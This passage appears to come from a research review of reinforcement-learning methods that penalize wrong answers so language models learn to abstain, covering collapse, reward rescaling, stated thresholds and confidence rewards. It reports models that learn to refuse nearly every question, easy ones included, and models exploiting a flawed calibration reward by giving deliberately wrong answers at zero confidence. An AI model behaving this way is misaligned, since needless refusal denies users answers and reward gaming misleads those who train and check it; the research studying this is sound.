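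Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help, because that version averages over the original model's responses and so grows without limit as the trained model stops giving answers that were once common. Che and colleagues calculate that it would keep the answer rate above a minimum roughly proportional to β. They add that standard training doesn't use this direction, but in practice it sometimes does. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that GRPO programs usually implement the anchor in a way that accidentally reverses its direction, at least for a single choice such as whether to answer.

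This accidental protection is limited. Without group normalization, and with β = 0.01, the minimum answer rate in the example would be about 0.01 × 0.88/2.36, or 0.4%. The model would still refuse nearly everything, but it would give enough answers to learn something from them. Some developers leave out the anchor, as He and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both at λ = 4.5 on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, in a mixture designed to cause the collapse. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating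 it from samples. They did not use group normalization, so it couldn't have caused any collapse.

In all three runs, the smaller model quickly became very unlikely to answer. On 500 easy questions that the researchers had kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to respond.

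Che and colleagues repeated each run with the rewards on the hard questions switched off and everything else unchanged. In these comparison runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the penalties on the hard questions caused the model to refuse the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the pressure from the reward was exactly 0 on a fixed set of test prompts, and the anchor's pull was less than a billionth in the same units. The pressure from the reward was 108 in the comparison run that they measured.

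The larger model began more cautiously, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. It also collapsed within ten steps, although its caution might have seemed to prepare it better to choose between hard and easy questions. Its median probability of answering then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median reached 1.0 by the end. The average was only 0.65, so it was still refusing many of the easy questions. The comparison run had reached a median of 0.93 within the first ten steps. The larger model's recovery shows that a model can recover from the collapse, but Che and colleagues trained it only once, so they can't say how typical this is.

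### When the collapse should be expected

Che and colleagues show that their idealized model collapses only when three conditions all hold. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a decision mechanism whose response to confidence is limited, and the model must sample abstention as a choice during training.

Steeper penalties raise the threshold, which makes the first condition easier to meet because it holds whenever average accuracy is below the threshold. In a simulation with 55% accuracy, Che and colleagues found no collapse at λ = 1. At λ = 4.5, the trained policy answered no questions, although the best policy would have answered up to 47% of them, depending on how well the model could tell easy questions from hard ones. Their theory is therefore compatible with the success of some training experiments at λ = 1. Normalization doesn't change the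 threshold in those experiments, because it makes the effective penalty 1.

The proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It applies to a model that learns new answers during training only if separate parameters produce the answers and the refusals. A transformer uses the same parameters for both, and it may not have a single adjustable number that raises or lowers its willingness to answer every question. The Qwen models are transformers, so the tests show that the collapse can occur in transformers, but not how often or how quickly to expect it.

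The forced choice at the first token also differs from how chatbots usually decline. A chatbot can reason for several paragraphs before saying that it doesn't know, or give part of an answer with a warning. Che and colleagues didn't test these refusals. They also leave out some common features of training software, such as limits on the size of each update. They propose having the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only after training.

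Developers can check for the problem more easily than they can predict it. They need to track both coverage and average reward, with separate figures for questions the model is known to answer well. An average reward that rises towards 0 and stops there could mean that the model has learned to refuse everything.

### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which questions an examinee should answer, but its effect on training depends on the algorithm. Group normalization removes the multiplier. With mean-centering alone, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes every advantage 10 times as large, much like taking bigger training steps. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that advantages that are too large can make training unstable, while those that are too small slow it down.

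The multiplier matters more when different prompts have different penalties. He et al. trained models on prompts that stated thresholds t between 0 and 0.9, so the penalty ranged from 0 to 9. Without normalization, the prompts with the largest penalties can dominate training, because all prompts change the same parameters. One solution is to multiply each prompt's rewards by 1 − t, which keeps the penalty below 1.

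| Threshold t | Original rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) | Rewards multiplied by 1 − t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, −0.11 | 0.9, 0, −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0, −9 | 0.1, 0, −0.9 |

An examinee would make the same decisions under either set of rewards. But the difference between the rewards for abstaining and being wrong is 81 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1 under the original rewards, and nine times as large after rescaling. Rescaling also makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer 1 at every threshold, so the model learns the same thing from groups that contain only right and wrong answers, whatever threshold the prompt states.

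He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters using different amounts of rescaling. They multiplied the rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b = 0 leaves them unchanged and b = 1 rescales them fully. With b = 0, the model learned fairly early to abstain more at higher thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b = 0.5, it began to distinguish the thresholds clearly only after about 400 steps. With b = 1, it abstained almost equally often at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers trained the model once for each setting, so the exact timing may be due to chance. They eventually chose to change b gradually during training.

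The fully rescaled rewards are the reward version of penalized scoring with t subtracted from every score. Mean-centering removes this constant, so the two have identical effects on training. In training without normalization, the penalty and reward versions therefore differ because they give different weights to prompts with high and low thresholds, not because of loss aversion, as they can for people.

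## Training experiments with a fixed penalty

Several research groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for wrong answers in the reward. Some of the models learned to skip mainly the questions they would have got wrong, while others stopped answering altogether. Training also changed how many questions the models could answer correctly, whereas the usual analysis of exams assumes that a test-taker's knowledge is fixed.

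### One model for each penalty

After finding that finished models mostly ignored a stated penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In their main experiment, they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven characters who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out which from what they say. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with long chains of "if" and "if and only if". Each copy had a different penalty, λ, of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The researchers left out group normalization so that the size of the penalty could have its full effect.

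The model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

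The recovery at λ = 10 shows that the model had not lost the ability to solve easy puzzles. Besides difficulty, a limit on response length may have contributed to the refusals. The researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and before training the model exceeded this limit on 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. An unfinished response incurred half the penalty, or 10 points at λ = 20, while a quick "I don't know" incurred none.

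Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
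| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 2.5 percentage points but lowered the share of correct answers by 19. The increase is still worthwhile if an error loses 10 points, because the average score at that penalty rises from about 0.30 to 0.35.

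### The penalty as a disposition

The puzzle models all received the same prompt, which allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points. Yet one model answered nearly every puzzle and another answered none. The penalty had become part of each model's policy in training, whereas the Madrid pupils received it as an instruction and could stop following it when the rule changed.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty to see how well each level of caution suited different stakes. The table gives the average scores on MATH, with the best score for each scoring penalty in bold.

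| Training penalty | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

At each penalty λ, the model that scored highest was trained at or near that penalty. At λ = 2 and λ = 5, a model trained with the next lower penalty scored highest, but only by 0.01 or less. The differences were larger on the puzzles. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 at λ = 0 but −2.36 at λ = 20, where the model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.56.

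The researchers rescored the same answers under each penalty and didn't tell the models that the penalty had changed. A student whose exam was later marked under a different rule would look just as badly adapted. The comparison shows that training determined each model's level of caution, but not that a model would keep that level if told about a new penalty.

An experiment with medical multiple-choice questions compares stating the penalty in the prompt with training on it. Before penalty training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model abstained on 6.6% of questions when the prompt gave a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it gave a penalty of 5. Training with those penalties raised these rates to 46% and 93%. A model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on almost every question. This may have been sensible, because the threshold for answering at that penalty is 91%, and none of the medical models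 was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered.

Caution learned on one kind of question can also carry over to others. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with λ = 1 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Abstention on biomedical questions rose from 0.3% to 57%, and correct answers fell from 56% to 39%. On a set of reasoning tasks, abstention rose from 2% to 28%.

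### Different results from the same penalty

A penalty of 1 is the most common choice in this research, but it has produced very different amounts of abstention. In *TruthRL* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues compared it with a reward that treats abstentions as errors. This two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also received documents found by a search.

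| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The three-valued reward halved errors compared with the two-valued one and reduced correct answers by only 3.7 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

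Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the threshold to 75%, and deducting half a point for it, which lowers the threshold to 25%. The results fit the pattern in the MATH table. At λ = 1, the model trained with the standard reward of 0 for abstaining scores highest, at 0.37. At λ = 3, which has a threshold of 75%, the model trained with the half-point credit scores highest, at 0.03, compared with −0.02 for the standard reward and −0.23 for the half-point deduction.

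Gao and colleagues had much less success with the same three-valued reward. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.7% correct to 34.9%, and its abstention rate rose from 6% to 54%. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 23.0% correct to 11.9% and abstained on 83% of the questions.

A small change in the reward can also change the outcome sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. They gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward for abstaining.

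| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Abstention, Granite 3.3 2B | Abstention, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a single figure could be off by as much as 10 points, but the jump for the Granite model is far larger than that.

Much of the variation between studies correlates with the model's accuracy before training. The next table covers the runs with a penalty of 1.

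| Study | Model | Accuracy when answering, before training | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 71% | 16% |
| Wei and colleagues, with documents | Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 32% |
| Wei and colleagues, with documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues | Granite 3.3 2B | 48% | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues, no documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 45% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 54% |
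| Wei and colleagues, no documents | Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 83% |

An ideal test-taker would also abstain more on a test where they knew less, so this pattern doesn't prove that the less accurate models became too cautious. But it fits the theory of collapse, in which a model is at risk only if answering every question loses points overall. At λ = 1, that happens when accuracy is below 50%. Che and colleagues suggest that supplying documents may have protected the TruthRL models by raising their accuracy.

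### Rewards that depend on the question

*TIAR* (May 2026) criticizes the three-valued reward because it always sets the threshold at 50%, however hard the question is. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the model's chance of being right, estimated from its other responses to the same question. A model would then gain almost a point for declining a question it has almost no chance of getting right, and lose almost a point for declining an easy one.

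The adjustment doesn't change the threshold, because answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is less than the 1 − 2p for abstaining only when p is below one half. It strengthens the incentive that the original reward already gave the model. With a fixed threshold, a score-maximizer already abstains on hard questions and answers easy ones, so the fixed threshold isn't a flaw.

Changing the reward itself also altered the normalized advantages of correct answers, so the researchers added the adjustment after normalization. With Llama 3.1 8B, the new method improved decisions about when to abstain on 17 of 31 question sets, and average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the standard reward. The researchers trained each model once, for 20 steps on 656 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

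The KARL reward does move the threshold for answering. It treats abstentions as errors if at least one response in a group is correct, and gives them +1 if none is. A question that the model gets right one time in ten would produce at least one correct answer in a group of eight 57% of the time. The reward therefore often encourages the model to answer when its chance of being right is far below the 50% threshold.

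Together with a change in the order of training, this reward gave Llama 3.1 8B 42.7% correct answers and 16.7% errors on Natural Questions, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the standard three-valued reward. Gao and colleagues rate their method higher for both models they tested, using a reliability score that gives credit for answering more questions. With penalized scoring, however, their method scores higher for Llama (0.26 to 0.23) but lower for Qwen2.5 (0.02 to 0.07) at λ = 1, and lower for both at λ = 3.

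### Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

A model that gives fewer correct answers after training may have lost knowledge, or it may be declining questions it could still answer. The best way to find out is to make it answer every question. When Che and colleagues did this with their collapsed models, the models still got nearly all the easy questions right, so the penalty had changed how often they answered but left their knowledge largely intact.

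Other experiments show real gains in ability. In the TruthRL runs with documents, the share of questions Llama answered correctly rose by 7.8 percentage points after training, although the model abstained three times as often. Before training it had abstained on 7.7% of the questions, so answering all of those correctly would not quite account for the gain. The model probably became better at using the documents.

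Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, isolated such gains with a control experiment. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic problems with a choice between a safe reply, which earned a fixed reward even when it was false, and a risky reply that needed supporting work. In some runs, a checker rewarded the risky reply only if the work was valid. In others, rewards were random, with the same average at the start. In runs where risky replies remained common, the share with valid work rose from 77% to about 86% with the checker but stayed at 77% with random rewards. In a set of runs where validity rose by 12 points, the researchers attribute about 11 points to better work and only 1 to the model avoiding problems it couldn't solve.

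Teaching a model to abstain can also damage its abilities. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained some copies of the Granite model on example answers in which "I don't know" replaced every answer the model had got wrong. One of these copies later abstained on 5% of MATH problems and got 25% right, compared with 46% for the original model. Another copy, which skipped this step and never learned to abstain, got 66% right. Abstention can't explain such a large difference, so the example answers are probably the cause. The researchers found that training on them had made the model abstain in about 60% of its replies, and reinforcement learning did not repair the damage.

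Mohamadi and colleagues gave the MATH problems that their penalized models had declined to answer to the model trained without a penalty. This unpenalized model solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 34% of those the λ = 1 model declined, so the λ = 1 model had mostly declined hard ones. The unpenalized model solved 75% of the problems the λ = 10 model declined, still below the 91% threshold at that penalty. The penalized models therefore chose reasonably well which problems to decline, but because they were never forced to answer, we don't know how many of those problems they could have solved themselves.

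The researchers came closer to forcing an answer by giving the λ = 1 puzzle model the same puzzle again when it abstained, up to 64 times in all. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had first declined. It was not necessarily wrong to decline them, because an attempt that reaches no solution may leave little reason to answer. On reasoning problems, the chance of being right depends on how a particular attempt goes as well as on what the model knows.

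### Whether early abstention prevents learning

Students usually face an exam penalty after they have finished studying, but a model faces a training penalty while it is still learning. If the model abstains on hard problems from the start, it produces few correct solutions for training to reinforce, so it may never learn to solve problems it could have learned to solve with practice.

Gao and colleagues call a version of this problem the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and training on each of these groups makes the model more likely to abstain. With 64 questions per update, the smallest number tested, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With 128 or 256, accuracy still fell sharply at first.

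Their solution is to let the model practise answering first. In the first stage, they use an ordinary accuracy reward on some of the questions and the KARL reward on the rest, and in the second, they use the KARL reward on all of them. The table shows how the mixture in the first stage affected Llama's final results on Natural Questions.

| Questions with the accuracy reward in stage one | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
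|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

In the last row, the first stage eliminated abstention, so the second had no abstentions to reinforce. This confirms in practice that reinforcement learning can't teach a response the model never gives. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty on MATH, where the Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards.

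These experiments don't show whether the cautious models learned less. Llama answered 56.3% of Natural Questions correctly after training on accuracy alone, and 34.9% after training with the three-valued reward. But the second model declined 53.6% of the questions. If it could have answered 40% of those correctly, the two models would be equally capable, and declining would still have been the better choice at λ = 1. Gao and colleagues would have to make both models answer every question to find out whether the second learned less.

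Models trained with low penalties show little sign of having learned less. On MATH, the model trained at λ = 1 gave almost as many correct answers as the one trained without a penalty. On the puzzles, it solved 92.5% after repeated attempts, while the model trained without a penalty solved about 84% in one attempt and 88% by majority vote over many attempts.

High penalties are more worrying. The puzzle model trained without a penalty must have solved at least half of the hard puzzles, because a third of all puzzles were hard and it got only 16% of all puzzles wrong. The λ = 10 model declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles throughout training. It may have been able to solve some of them, but it had far fewer chances to practise answering.

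Bottman and Oblomkov describe training near the threshold as a race between becoming more accurate and learning to abstain. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, and at first 70% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of about 3, the threshold is 75%, so answering should have lost points at first. The model kept answering anyway, which the researchers attribute to its accuracy rising above the threshold before it learned to abstain. With a penalty of about 9, the threshold is 90%, and the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. The researchers ran the experiment once at the lower penalty and twice at the higher one.

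The logic problems support this explanation more strongly. In nine pairs of runs where the safe reply initially earned more reward, the model kept giving the risky reply in five of the runs with the checker and in none with random rewards. The researchers also tried giving a large reward for risky replies at first and reducing it later. On the harder problems, the model trained this way kept giving the risky, honest reply at least 67% of the time when it was the right one. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. The equivalent for penalized scoring would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this with abstention.

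### What leading laboratories do

The main models in these experiments have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and answered questions whose answers a program or another model could check. Even so, on MATH, between 10% and 21% of the answers that Mohamadi and colleagues counted as wrong differed from the reference answer only in notation. A high penalty magnifies the effect of each grading error and can train a model to decline problems it has solved. For essays or advice, where an answer may be partly right, a grader would have to decide much more often what counts as an error.

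Leading laboratories also train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions are undocumented. More is known about Tulu 3, one of the open models in Moon's experiments. During reinforcement learning, its developers gave a fixed reward for correct answers and nothing for wrong ones, so that stage never made abstaining better than guessing. The public can't tell whether a penalty in training is part of why models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstain.

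## Training one model to follow whatever penalty is stated

A model trained with a fixed penalty learns one level of caution, so a developer who wants several levels needs several models, whereas a student can adjust when given new instructions. To give a single model this flexibility, researchers vary the penalty during training and state it in each prompt. Because the reward then depends on a number in the prompt, reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to abstain more when the penalty is higher.

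### Two early attempts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach explicit risk thresholding. A different team wrote *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each problem, they picked a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated the rule in the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and deducted the matching penalty for a wrong answer.

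Wu and colleagues then tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Training had made the model more cautious, but its abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It declined too many problems even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and often did worse there than a model with ordinary training. They suggest that mixing so many thresholds makes the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

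Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH. For each problem, they picked the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The trained model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 across the five models they had trained separately.

The researchers think the model treated the changing penalty partly as noise in the reward. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its best policy depends only on the average penalty. The five penalties average 3.6, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 78%. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

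According to He and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues also argue that a single model doesn't have enough capacity to be optimal at every penalty. If that were the main obstacle, better training methods wouldn't remove it.

### Keeping the penalty in the learning signal

He and colleagues blame the training algorithm instead. Wu and colleagues had used group normalization, which usually keeps the size of the penalty from affecting the updates. When He and colleagues repeated that method, the model again abstained about equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%.

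Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the normalization. It also gradually shrinks the rewards for prompts with high thresholds, from their original values to 1 − t times those values.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half were reading questions that sometimes lacked the passages needed to answer them. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was at least a threshold t, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." The prompt did not mention points.

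As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the trained model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with explicit risk thresholding, a constant penalty of 1, or an ordinary accuracy reward barely changed.

The average accuracy of 81% is still 9 percentage points below the 90% threshold, and accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy on the questions the model answered fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. The scores, again divided by 1 + λ, are averaged over the same thresholds. The accuracy and shortfall figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

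| Benchmark | Accuracy with abstention disabled | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Score, 4B model | Score, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 92% | 0.0 | 0.477 | 0.504 |
| MATH | 71% | 0.0 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 68% | 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67% | 1.5 | 0.262 | 0.336 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36% | 15.7 | −0.016 | 0.112 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 20% | 9.0 | 0.056 | 0.091 |
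| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 14% | 25.9 | −0.048 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 5% | 38.1 | −0.107 | −0.132 |

MATH is the clearest success. The model got 71% of the problems right when it had to answer all of them, but its shortfall of 0.0 means that at the 90% threshold it got at least 89.5% of the problems it chose to answer right. The shortfall of 9.0 on AIME is what the model would get if it met every threshold up to 80% and then declined every problem at 90%, because the researchers count accuracy as 0 when a model gives no answers.

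The model failed on SimpleQA Verified, where RLEC left a shortfall of 38.1 points. A model that answered every question with 5% accuracy would do hardly worse, with a shortfall of about 41 points. RLEC raised the score from −0.213 with the ordinary accuracy reward to −0.107, but the answers the model still gave were right only slightly more often than if it had answered everything. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge. Missing knowledge doesn't explain why the model tries to answer the many questions it can't, because with accurate confidence it could meet a 90% threshold by answering very few.

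He and colleagues raised the threshold one percentage point at a time on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and the model abstained steadily more often. Abstention kept rising smoothly from 90% to 95%, although training had never used thresholds above 90%, so the model hadn't simply memorized a few settings. Wrong answers also decreased much faster than right ones, so the model was mainly declining problems it would have got wrong.

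### Why similar training gave weaker results

Leaving out normalization isn't enough by itself. A model trained with fully shrunken rewards from the start doesn't learn to distinguish thresholds, as He and colleagues found. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used the same kind of rewards, also without normalization. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions from TriviaQA with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%.

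Training reduced coverage from 79% to 28%, but raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the trained model's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. In a control experiment, the prompts stated different thresholds but the reward always used 75%, and the same increase in the stated threshold lowered coverage by 2.2 points. Matching the reward to the stated threshold therefore didn't make the model more responsive to it. Since 75% is the average of the three training thresholds, a model that ignored the prompt would have had the same incentives in both experiments.

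The amount of training also differed greatly. Each run by Terven and colleagues used 12,096 responses, while He and colleagues used 1.2 million, going through 30,000 questions five times with eight responses per question each time.

Too little training may also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues found a weak response. They left out normalization and didn't shrink the rewards at all, a setting that worked for He and colleagues. But they report results only up to step 150, whereas the RLEC run lasted nearly 600 steps. In that run, the abstention rate at the 90% threshold didn't separate from the rates at lower thresholds until about halfway through. The models and questions also differed, so this explanation is a guess. More training probably wouldn't have made explicit risk thresholding work, since it also failed when He and colleagues repeated it at full length.

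### Teaching decisions by example

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow a threshold without reinforcement learning. Moon first estimated the model's chance of answering each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions correctly, then fine-tuned it on examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. Each example showed an answer if the estimated chance exceeded the threshold and an abstention otherwise.

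The model did not apply the rule to thresholds it wasn't trained on. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. One reason may be that the training examples at 90% were almost all abstentions, so the model could learn little from them.

Adding training examples at thresholds of 30% and 70% helped. Coverage now fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and the share of questions with contradictory decisions dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model also beat the always-abstain baseline at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. But its decisions at an unseen threshold matched the intended decisions for that threshold no better than they matched those for a neighbouring trained threshold. Moon trained this version only once. It also had 50% more examples, so the additional training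 may have helped as much as the additional thresholds.

Both versions were very sensitive to wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90% in the first version and from 5% to 93% in the second. When the prompt described the rule through penalties instead, the first version answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

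OLMo 3 may also have learned little about itself. A copy trained on decisions that suited a different model was about as good at choosing which questions to answer, which suggests that OLMo 3 had mainly learned which questions are hard in general. The results were better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, which it had not seen in training, its average score rose from −0.054 to +0.088, and training on its own decisions worked better than training on another model's.

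### Reporting confidence and applying the threshold outside the model

Another approach is to train a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then have a simple program withhold any answer whose confidence is below the threshold t. Training only has to make the confidence accurate, and raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers, however badly the model interprets scoring rules.

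The best-known method of this kind is RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) by Damani and colleagues. The model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward works out to

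p² − (c − p)².

The average score is highest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but 0.27 if it reports 90%. When c = p, the average score also rises with p, so the model still gains by getting more answers right.

This reward is related to penalized scoring. Suppose an outside program submits an answer only if the model's reported confidence reaches a threshold t, and a submitted answer earns 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. The average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues show. The RLCR reward therefore trains the model for every penalty at once, without stating or sampling any of them.

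Wu and colleagues derived the same kind of reward after explicit risk thresholding failed, and it worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems, applying outside thresholds raised their 4-billion-parameter model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. These increases measure how much each model gains from abstaining, not how many problems it solves. The training also carried over to factual questions in SimpleQA, where the small model's confidence was about as well calibrated as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

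Che and colleagues tested confidence reports on the mixture of easy and hard questions that had led their models to refuse every question. A model that answers every question during training keeps getting feedback on its answers, so it can't stop learning by refusing to answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, the researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have stated their confidence in words.

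### Confidence rewards that a model can exploit

A confidence reward that measures only calibration can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose, because the model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A student could exploit the same rule by writing an answer they know is wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Whatever its chance of being right, a model must earn the most on average by reporting that chance honestly, and this average must never fall as the chance rises. RLCR meets both conditions, but doubling the weight of its Brier term breaks the second. An honest model with probability p of being right then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which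 is negative when p is between zero and one half. With a 30% chance of being right, it loses 0.12 on average, so it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report zero confidence, which earns 0.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
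|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard and medium questions, as the theory predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level. Some models trained with exploitable rewards gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

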